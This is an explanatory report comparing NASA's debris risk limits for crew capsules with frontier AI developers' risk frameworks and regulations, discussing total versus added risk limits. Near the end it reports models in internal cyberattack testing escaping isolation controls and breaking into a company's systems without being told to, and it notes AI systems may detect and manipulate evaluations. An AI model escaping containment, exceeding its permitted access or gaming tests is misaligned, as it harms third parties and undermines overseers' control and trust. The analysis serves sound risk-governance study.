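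Those warnings cover only the pieces that radar can track. For smaller pieces, NASA calculated that the risk of debris penetrating the station's critical parts settled at about twice its earlier level. The station's director, Robyn Gatens, put the odds at 1 in 50,000 per orbit before the test and between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 25,000 after it, so a doubling is the upper end of her range. At 6,000 orbits a year, the annual chance of at least one penetration rose from about 11% to between 17% and 21%.

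NASA found that the risk of a millimetre-sized fragment hitting a robotic satellite in low orbit rose by only about 5%. Many of these satellites fly well above the debris cloud. A break-up also probably increases the number of centimetre-sized pieces, which threaten the station's well-shielded modules, by a larger proportion than the number of millimetre-sized ones, which were already very common.

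Neither figure is for a docked capsule, which flies at the station's height but has thinner protection. A 5% rise in debris risk would increase the illustrative capsule's total risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 194, and a doubling would increase it to 1 in 125. One government's decision could therefore have increased a capsule's risk by more than its designers had reduced it through years of work on shielding.

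American officials and outside experts responded by calling for an end to such tests. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive missile tests against satellites, and that December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against the resolution. Such a pledge can prevent a sudden increase in the flux, but it doesn't remove debris already in orbit or bind the two countries whose tests had done the most damage.

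### How drag clears low orbits

Even at 400 km there is enough air to slow an object down, so that it gradually spirals lower and burns up. Drag slows an object in proportion to its cross-section divided by its mass. For a solid sphere of diameter d and density ρ, that ratio is

A/m = 3/(2ρd).

An aluminium particle 1 mm across loses height about ten times as fast as one 1 cm across. A steel particle is more dangerous than an aluminium one of the same size, and it also stays up nearly three times as long because steel is nearly three times as dense.

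Height matters even more, because the air thins out quickly. Locke, Colvin and colleagues (2024), in *Cost and Benefit Analysis of Mitigating, Tracking, and Remediating Orbital Debris*, use these heights for a dead satellite that has to come down within a given time:

| Time to re-entry | Height of the disposal orbit |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 650 km |
| 15 years | 600 km |
| 5 years | 550 km |
| 1 year | 450 km |
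| Almost immediate | 300 km |

NASA expected more than 90% of the Cosmos 1408 fragments to re-enter within five years, or by November 2026. Other debris in the station's orbit also re-enters on its own, but more keeps arriving from above. Particles of 1 to 3 mm take seven or eight years to come down from 800 km, so they would keep passing through the station's orbit for about that long even if no more were created at that altitude.

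Debris also falls out of orbit sooner when the Sun is active, because the upper atmosphere heats up and expands, which increases the drag. Radar counts of debris 6 mm to 1 cm wide at 700 to 750 km fell slightly between 2021 and 2025, though counts rose in some busier orbits. NASA thinks rising solar activity may be the reason for the drop. A drop in the flux over a few years is therefore weak evidence that a policy is working.

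### From 25 years to 5

Under the US government's standard practices, a satellite in low orbit should come down within 25 years of the end of its mission. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has cut this limit to 5 years for the commercial satellites it licenses, and the European Space Agency has adopted the same 5-year limit for its own spacecraft.

The 25-year rule can increase the risk to spacecraft in lower orbits. Operators can comply by moving a dead satellite down to 650 km, where it may shed particles, explode or collide with something for the next 25 years. The debris then falls through every orbit below, including the station's. In two of Locke and colleagues' three models, satellites that followed the rule caused more damage over the next 30 years than they would have if left in place.

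A shorter limit is cheap. For a medium-sized satellite at 1,000 km, meeting a 5-year limit instead of a 25-year limit adds about $17,000 to $86,000 to the cost of launching its fuel. Locke and colleagues estimated that even a 15-year limit would bring benefits worth 20 to 750 times its cost, and that the net benefit would keep growing as the limit was shortened to immediate re-entry.

These estimates assume that 90% of disposals succeed, but the actual rate was between 40% and 70%. Government operators share responsibility for this shortfall. *Cost and Benefit Analysis of Orbital Debris Remediation* (Colvin, Karcz and Wusk, 2023) cites European figures showing that civil and military operators met the 25-year rule less often in the 2010s than commercial operators did.

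The rule is also slow to take effect. A satellite launched in 2026 for a five-year mission could stay in orbit until 2036 under the new limit and until 2056 under the old one, so the new limit might not change where that satellite is before 2036.

### Large objects or small fragments?

Both studies come from NASA's policy office and measure debris risk in dollars. Colvin and colleagues estimated what American operators lose each year to collision warnings, avoidance manoeuvres and destroyed satellites. They then recalculated the losses as if someone had removed either the 50 most worrying derelicts or 100,000 pieces between 1 and 10 cm wide.

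Removing the small pieces saved $23 million in the first year, compared with $3.5 million for removing the derelicts. Payback time is a fairer comparison, because those savings depend on how many objects the study chose to remove. Using lasers to push small pieces into the atmosphere would pay for itself in two to seven years. Towing the derelicts down to a controlled re-entry would take at least 24 years to pay for itself, and 94 at the highest cost.

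Large objects do most of their harm by breaking up, which is rare. The study estimated that the 50 derelicts would be involved in an average of 0.03 collisions a year. Over six years, roughly the time between SpaceX's contract and its first crewed flight, the chance of at least one collision would be about 17%.

The 2024 study covered operators worldwide and debris down to 1 mm. Locke and colleagues simulated 30 years with and without each measure and counted the difference in losses as the benefit:

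| Measure | Cost | Benefit per dollar over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 50 derelicts | About $0.7 billion to $13 billion | About $0.10 to $10 |
| Nudge derelicts with lasers when they are about to collide | $360 million to $1.1 billion, plus $15 million to $50 million a year | Less than $1 to $300 |
| Remove 50,000 pieces of 1 to 10 cm with lasers | $15 million to $300 million | Less than $1 to $100 |

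In this study, as in the earlier one, removing small debris brings benefits sooner. Removing large objects would eventually do more good, but that could take hundreds of years.

It is harder to say whether this holds for crews. Locke and colleagues put no monetary value on human life, and Colvin and colleagues left out the vehicles that carry crews. Their $500 million estimate for a damaging hit on the station covers repairs and lost work and assumes everyone on board gets to safety.

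The lasers also target debris larger than most of the pieces that threaten a capsule. If a capsule fails when hit by particles wider than 3 mm, and the number of particles wider than a given diameter falls with the 3.2 power of that diameter, only about 2% of its critical hits from man-made debris come from pieces wider than 1 cm. Removing all of those pieces would barely change the capsule's risk. It would help the station much more, because the station's best shields stop anything smaller.

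Reducing the risk to capsule crews soon would require removing debris a few millimetres across. Removing derelicts might also help, because old paint and insulation flake off them. Preventing this shedding accounts for 54% of the benefit of removing the 50 derelicts in the model based on ORDEM, NASA's debris environment model, but about 0.2% in a model based on its European counterpart. If ORDEM is right, removing derelicts would gradually reduce the debris that threatens capsules once existing flakes had fallen out of orbit, which takes years.

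### The trouble with millimetre-sized debris

Aiming a laser at a particle requires knowing where it is. The radars that detect debris of a few millimetres point at a fixed patch of sky, and particles cross the beam too quickly to calculate their orbits precisely. A US intelligence research program is trying to track pieces as small as 1 mm, but in 2024 Locke and colleagues considered the methods too theoretical to estimate their cost.

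Even counting the debris is difficult. Goldstone, the more sensitive of NASA's two main debris radars, can't distinguish SpaceX's Starlink satellites from small debris, because large objects overload its receiver. In September 2025, Goldstone's transmitting antenna turned too far and went out of service for repairs.

Two proposals avoid the need for tracking. One is a "sweeper", a large sheet or shield placed in orbit for debris to hit. Locke and colleagues estimate that, even with ORDEM's high particle counts, a sweeper would have to catch about 40 times as many valuable targets as expected before it was worth its cost.

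The other option is to release 20 to 40 tons of tungsten dust at 1,100 km. The grains, less than a tenth of a millimetre wide, would collide with small debris and slow it down, and the dust and debris would sink together. This would cost $408 million to $816 million and might clear 1.2 billion pieces of 1 to 3 mm. The study's experts thought spacecraft could withstand the dust, but trillions of grains would pass through the orbits of crewed stations, so the method would need much more testing first.

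Removing small debris is also legally difficult. A country needs permission to remove another country's debris, and nobody can tell who launched an untracked fragment.

There may also be much less of this debris than ORDEM predicts. Estimates of the number of pieces larger than 1 mm in low orbit range from 30 million in the European model to 1.8 billion in ORDEM. Locke and colleagues cite a 2017 NASA analysis that found ORDEM 3.0 had overpredicted mission-ending damage to robotic satellites by a factor of five. If the same were true for the illustrative capsule, its total risk would be 1 in 294, which meets the 1 in 270 limit without inspections. NASA has updated ORDEM since then, and satellites fail differently from capsules, so designers can't assume the lower figure. But better measurements could change the calculated risk more than any removal project now proposed.

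### The call for a lead agency

The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel recognised that NASA could not solve the debris problem alone. In its report for 2017, the panel asked the National Space Council, which coordinates space policy for the White House, to put one agency in charge of preventing new debris and reducing the hazard from existing debris. The national space policies of 2006 and 2010 had already addressed debris, and companies were by then planning constellations of thousands of satellites.

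The government has since acted on parts of the problem. In 2018 a presidential directive made the Commerce Department responsible for collision warnings to civil and commercial operators, but these warnings cover only objects large enough to track. A national research plan followed in 2021, and a 2022 implementation plan called for sensors to measure millimetre-sized debris between 600 and 1,000 km. By 2026 NASA still lacked that data, and its 2027 test flight of a new sensor will go no higher than 450 km.

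The disposal rules show why the panel wanted a single agency in charge. In 2024 the FCC gave commercial satellites 5 years to come down, while NASA still allowed its own spacecraft 25 years.

### Who could act in time

Governments are the most likely to pay for debris removal. Colvin and colleagues found that removal would probably benefit any one operator too little to justify the cost, although the combined benefit to all operators is large. Governments also set the disposal rules and decide whether to test weapons.

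SpaceX has to protect Crew Dragon from debris, and as a large satellite operator it can also limit that debris somewhat by itself. It has begun to lower many of its Starlink satellites, and any that fail in a lower orbit will come down sooner.

None of these measures could have achieved a 65% cut during Crew Dragon's development, between 2014 and 2020. Even under a 5-year rule, a satellite launched in 2014 for a five-year mission could have stayed in orbit until 2024. The collisions that towing derelicts would prevent probably would not have happened in those years anyway. Nobody had a working way to remove millimetre-sized debris.

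Starliner's development has taken more than twelve years so far. Particles can fall from 800 km in that time, but this would have reduced the debris only if the supply of new particles had stopped near the start.

The flux can rise quickly, as it did after the Russian test, but it falls much more slowly. A vehicle program therefore has to design for the expected debris and leave some margin for a sudden increase. Shorter disposal times and removal projects that start now would mainly benefit crews who fly from the late 2030s on.

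## Numeric limits for AI and risks outside a developer's control

Companies that build advanced AI models, like capsule designers who cannot control the debris in orbit, face risks outside their control. An attacker who cannot misuse one company's model may be able to use a rival's, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026 because the overall danger also depends on those other developers.

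Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety policy sets a numeric limit like NASA's 1 in 270. Both policies describe dangerous things a model might be able to do and the precautions the company should take if the model can do them.

### Outside risk in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is meant to prevent severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A group of company leaders judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's top management makes the final decision.

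That group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models at the same level. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

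Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it. The criticism focused on the statement that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements", but the next sentence of OpenAI's announcement gave the conditions. How much they protect people depends mostly on the condition that an adjustment not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI doesn't put a number on a "meaningful" increase. The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than a rival's could still allow a large reduction. If a rival's safeguards stopped half of all dangerous attempts and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could reduce its own to 51% and still meet that condition.

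Competitors' models have less effect on OpenAI's capability measurements. For biological weapons, OpenAI assesses how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous model that a competitor released in 2026 would not lower the measured capability of OpenAI's own model.

This framework is due for replacement. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI was still using it in September, when *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

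Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in separating a company's own risk from everyone else's. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong precautions, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

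The policy therefore has one list of precautions that Anthropic plans to take by itself and a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. It does promise to delay its work in some situations, which depend on its competitors. These apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

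| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

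None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if several companies are close together and one is careless, which is the case it is worried about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

Anthropic has to explain that judgement publicly. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risk that remains after its precautions, and it has promised to acknowledge a significant risk even if other companies' models make its own contribution relatively small. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it.

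In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI considers it better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from levels of capability that could lead to severe harm. In the February 2025 version, Google noted that some precautions do much less good if only one company takes them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what other companies did. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, welcomes the framework's stricter security standard but criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

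Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that wording, a model could be rated below the highest level if a competitor's model already offered the same help.

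### California's law and the European code

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

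The word "contribute" means that the law covers what a model adds, and its exclusions make this clearer. A developer is not responsible for information that people could already get in much the same form from a public source, such as a textbook, unless that source is an AI model of the same general kind. This is stricter than comparing a model with everything already on the market, because the same answer from another company's chatbot would not exempt the developer.

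Companies that follow the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI decide in advance which risks from a model they will accept. For each type of systemic risk, they define measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The tiers may include probability estimates, but the code sets no maximum probability.

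In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). The rules let each company choose its own level of acceptable risk, whereas NASA set the limit its contractors had to meet.

### Proposals for a number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for numeric limits in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They compared two ways to decide whether a model is too dangerous. A capability threshold is an ability the model must not have without extra safeguards, while a risk threshold is the maximum acceptable level of risk. They considered risk thresholds more principled but much harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

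One of their examples is a rule that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. This limits the increase in likelihood rather than the total, so it avoids the problem of outside risk.

*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reviews how developers set thresholds to keep extreme risks at acceptable levels. OpenAI and Anthropic followed part of the 2024 advice by relying on capability thresholds, but their policies don't give the probabilities behind those thresholds.

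Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates risks in words rather than numbers. The report calls it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe, undetected misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies) that affects their behaviour in general. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000, a 500-fold difference and much larger than the differences NASA's engineers argued over.

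In May 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate the probability that a highly advanced AI would escape human control. He named this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, a physicist who considered the odds that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

Other proposals limit something easier to measure. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, set a limit of less than 1 in 20 on how often a model could answer certain forbidden questions in tests. Such a rate doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it isn't a probability of catastrophe. To estimate that probability from the rate, xAI would need to know how many people ask such questions and what they could do with the answers.

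In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive outlines legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI development, meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Amodei, 2026). Even a limit on speed is hard to define. Anthropic's own policy has a threshold for a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and the company revised it in April and July 2026 because it had trouble specifying what would count.

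### The argument from outside risk

The parallel between NASA's debris problem and a limit on AI risk is an inference. OpenAI has compared its safety work with aviation and nuclear power, but not with this problem. As an argument against limiting total risk, the parallel has three steps:

1. Part of the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on attackers, open-weight models and rival developers.
2. No single developer can push that part below some level.
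3. A limit on total risk below that level therefore fails, however safe the developer's own model is.

There is good evidence that some AI risk is outside a developer's control. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A company can refuse to let anyone attack a power grid with its model, but it can't stop people from downloading a similar model from someone else half a year later. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise describes the present as a brief window for defenders before offensive abilities become widely available.

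The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. But the centre said that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Its report is therefore evidence that ordinary crime is growing, but is of little use for estimating the annual chance of a catastrophe.

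The second step is weaker. A developer can reduce outside risk by helping people defend themselves, for example by finding flaws in widely used software before attackers do. It can also partly control resold access by looking for stolen or shared accounts. But no developer can take back model weights that people have already downloaded or force a rival to adopt safeguards, so some outside risk will remain.

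The third step is the same arithmetic that puts a floor under a capsule's loss-of-crew probability. Suppose that the background risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 500 a year, that a new model would add 1 in 10,000, and that the limit is 1 in 1,000. These values are invented. If the two risks are independent, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.002)(1 − 0.0001) = 0.0021, or about 1 in 476.

The model fails a limit on total risk, and would fail even if it added no risk, because the background risk alone is twice the limit. If the same limit applied only to added risk, the model would pass, because it adds a tenth of the allowed amount.

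To meet the limit on total risk with this model in use, the world would have to cut the background risk by 55%, to about 1 in 1,100. One developer probably couldn't do that. Also, a limit that every model fails can't be used to tell a good model from a bad one. A model that added a risk of 1 in 100 would fail it too, although it would be a hundred times as dangerous as this one.

If total risk exceeds the limit, a government still learns that the world as a whole is too dangerous, and it can respond by regulating every developer or strengthening defences. A limit on total risk therefore makes more sense as a target for governments than as a test for one company's model. Anthropic similarly recommends precautions for the whole industry that it will not promise to take alone.

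### What corresponds to debris

The argument is sound for background risk, but debris is not really a background risk, because it can kill a capsule's crew only if NASA chooses to launch them. The 1 in 270 limit was therefore a limit on the risk that a mission added to its crew's lives, and NASA counted debris in full even though no engineer could control where it came from.

The AI risk most like debris is that attackers will misuse the developer's own model. The developer can't control how many attackers there are, but it decides whether to expose the model to them. Its safeguards also affect how many attackers succeed, just as a spacecraft's shield affects how many debris impacts cause damage.

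| Risk | Who controls the source | If the developer doesn't release the model | Closest counterpart for a capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through other companies' models or existing tools | Other people | Mostly stays the same | A danger to people who are not on board |
| Catastrophe through misuse of this model | Attackers, but the developer controls access and safeguards | Mostly disappears, unless someone steals the model | Debris |
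| Catastrophe from this model's own behaviour | Mostly the developer | Falls, but training and internal use remain | Faulty thrusters |

The debris case thus supports leaving the first row out of a developer's limit, but not the second. NASA never excluded debris from its loss-of-crew targets because it was outside the agency's control, so the case offers no precedent for a company to exclude misuse because it can't control attackers.

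Withholding a model is also a more realistic option for an AI company than not flying was for NASA, which needed capsules to keep its part of the station occupied. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In August, OpenAI paused its largest training run.

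The benefit of a pause depends partly on how soon others catch up. If the model in the example would add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year through misuse, and an equally dangerous open-weight model appeared after six and a half months anyway, holding it back would avoid a risk of only about 1 in 18,500. The delay could avoid more risk than that if defenders used the time to fix their software, and would avoid less if the attackers already had something nearly as good.

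That calculation treats competitors' progress as fixed, which is a bigger simplification for AI than for spacecraft. A capsule adds almost nothing to the debris in its orbit, but AI developers influence each other a great deal. Amodei admits that a company in the lead accelerates the field. If open-weight developers learn from the leading companies' models and methods, today's background risk partly results from earlier releases, and those developers would slow down if the leaders did. In that case, a pause would reduce the risk by more than 1 in 18,500.

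Amodei thinks developers' choices change the probability of an AI disaster, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He also thinks good practices spread because job candidates and customers reward them. He has an interest in this view, since it justifies building technology he considers dangerous. But if he is right about how much companies influence one another, they have less reason to treat outside risk as fixed.

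A model could also lower the total through this kind of influence. If the model in the example helped defenders enough to cut the background by 10%, the total would fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 526, even with the model's own contribution included. A developer might reasonably ask for credit for this. NASA gave similar credit for inspecting docked capsules, and the same question applies here of whether the measure works as well as assumed in the calculation. The developer would also be judging the benefits of its own product, which is a good reason to have someone else check.

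### How careless rivals make a model look safer

A limit on added risk also has a serious weakness, because the risk a model adds depends on what other developers do. Each company could meet the limit while the total risk kept rising. If ten developers each released a model that added just under 1 in 1,000 a year, all ten would meet the limit in the example, but the total would rise from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 83.

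One company can do the same thing over time. If it released six models in a year and found that each raised the annual risk by 1 in 5,000 over the model before, every release would pass. Together the six would add 1 in 833, which is over the limit.

Comparing every model with the same fixed year solves this second problem. OpenAI does this with its 2021 baseline for biological weapons. Anthropic similarly imagines a world with only the best AI models of 2023 when deciding whether a model could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons. To address the first problem, a regulator could divide a total risk allowance among developers, much as NASA divided its loss-of-crew requirement between the companies and its own program. Ten developers with an allowance of 1 in 10,000 each could then together add no more than 1 in 1,000.

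Attackers can also choose which model to use, which creates a stranger effect. Suppose that 100 capable groups try to misuse AI each year, and that 1 in 10,000 of those who get past a model's safeguards causes a catastrophe. If there is only one developer and its safeguards stop 99% of the groups, the annual risk is

100 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half of the groups that try it, and 80 of the 100 groups switch to it. The risk from the careful developer's model drops to 1 in 50,000, although its safeguards have not changed. The total risk rises to 1 in 249.

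The careful developer could respond in several ways:

| Careful developer's choice | Risk through its own model | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards that stop 99% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 249 |
| Relax them so that they stop 60% | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 208 |
| Withdraw the model, so that its 20 groups switch to the rival's | None | 1 in 200 |

Relaxing the safeguards would raise the total risk by 19%, even though the risk through this developer's model would stay within a limit of 1 in 1,000. The relaxed safeguards let through forty times as many attackers, but they are still more protective than the rival's. The developer could even argue that its relaxed model makes the world safer, since the total risk would be higher if it withdrew the model.

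Whether the addition looks acceptable depends on the comparison. The test in OpenAI's framework is whether relaxing safeguards would increase the overall risk, which compares the second row with the first. This is a better test than whether the world would be safer without the model, because a careless enough rival can make almost any release look harmless by that second test. Two careless developers with identical models could each claim to add no risk because the other's model would pose the same risk anyway, although together they would be responsible for all of it.

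The table assumes that each group tries only one model. If the groups stopped by the careful developer then went to the rival, the total risk would be about 1 in 200 with the careful developer's original safeguards and 1 in 185 with the relaxed ones. The safeguards would still help, but by much less. OpenAI's clause reflects a real difficulty, which is that a careless competitor can limit how much the company's own safeguards reduce risk.

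### A model's own behaviour

A developer's rivals are a much weaker excuse when the danger comes from its own model. In 2026 OpenAI was internally testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it.

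The breach did not require a malicious user, a careless competitor or a public release. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. NASA had probably underestimated the danger from Starliner's thrusters in a similar way.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring all the text its most capable models produce during this kind of training. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost. Like the mass of a debris shield, this cost is a reason a company might give for accepting more risk, but the decision is still the company's.

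Outsiders can still influence how a model behaves, for example by tampering with its training, and Anthropic's August report assesses deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate risk. Competition can also leave a company less time for testing. But a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make the company's own model less likely to escape, so a limit on the risk from a model's own behaviour need not allow for background risk. If a company should accept at most a 1 in 10,000 annual risk from this source, that limit should hold however careless the rest of the industry is.

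### No tested counterpart to the debris models

Any of these limits would require someone to estimate the risk, and the methods for AI are far less developed than NASA's. NASA could fire particles at its shields and count the holes in spacecraft that came back. Even so, its models were uncertain by a factor of several for the millimetre-sized debris that posed the greatest risk to a capsule.

Ruling out an added risk from AI above 1 in 10,000 a year with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, so experience will not show whether a model stays below that level. Analysts also cannot find the added risk by estimating the total risk with and without the model and subtracting. If they know only that the background risk is between 1 in 250 and 1 in 1,000 a year, that range is 30 times as wide as an added risk of 1 in 10,000.

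They would have to estimate the added risk directly, by tracing each way the model could lead to a catastrophe. The calculation with 100 groups of attackers is a very simple version of this. It resembles the debris calculation, with the number of attackers in place of the particle flux and the safeguards in place of the shield. Developers can test the safeguards by paying people to attack them. Anthropic, for instance, wants its own testers to become better at finding weaknesses than all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined.

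The other inputs are much harder to get, because nobody has good data on how many capable groups would attempt a catastrophe, or on how often one that got past the safeguards would succeed. Attackers also adapt, unlike debris, which hits a capsule at random. They look for the weakest part of a safeguard and tell others when they find it. A safeguard's 99% success rate in tests could therefore fall quickly after release. In the example, a fall to 95% would raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000.

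An AI model may affect tests of its own behaviour, whereas a shield that passes an impact test will behave in much the same way in orbit. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating evaluations, and its August report lists this among the limits of its assessment. The report also says that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that before continuing a major training run, companies write a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is safe. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. The company doubts that such arguments can easily be made as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

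These problems favour the approach that Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024, with a numeric limit in the background and capability thresholds for everyday decisions. A rough number can still be useful. If a company's own estimates for a model ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 a year, the company could not tell whether the model met a limit of 1 in 1,000. But the upper end would be alarming enough to justify more safeguards or a delay, and the company could next study the inputs that caused the wide range.

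The choice of baseline and evidence also needs an independent check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. Even within NASA, offices disagreed over how to assess the same two capsules. AI companies compete with each other and assess their own products, and a company that can choose its own baseline can make its added risk look smaller without changing the model.
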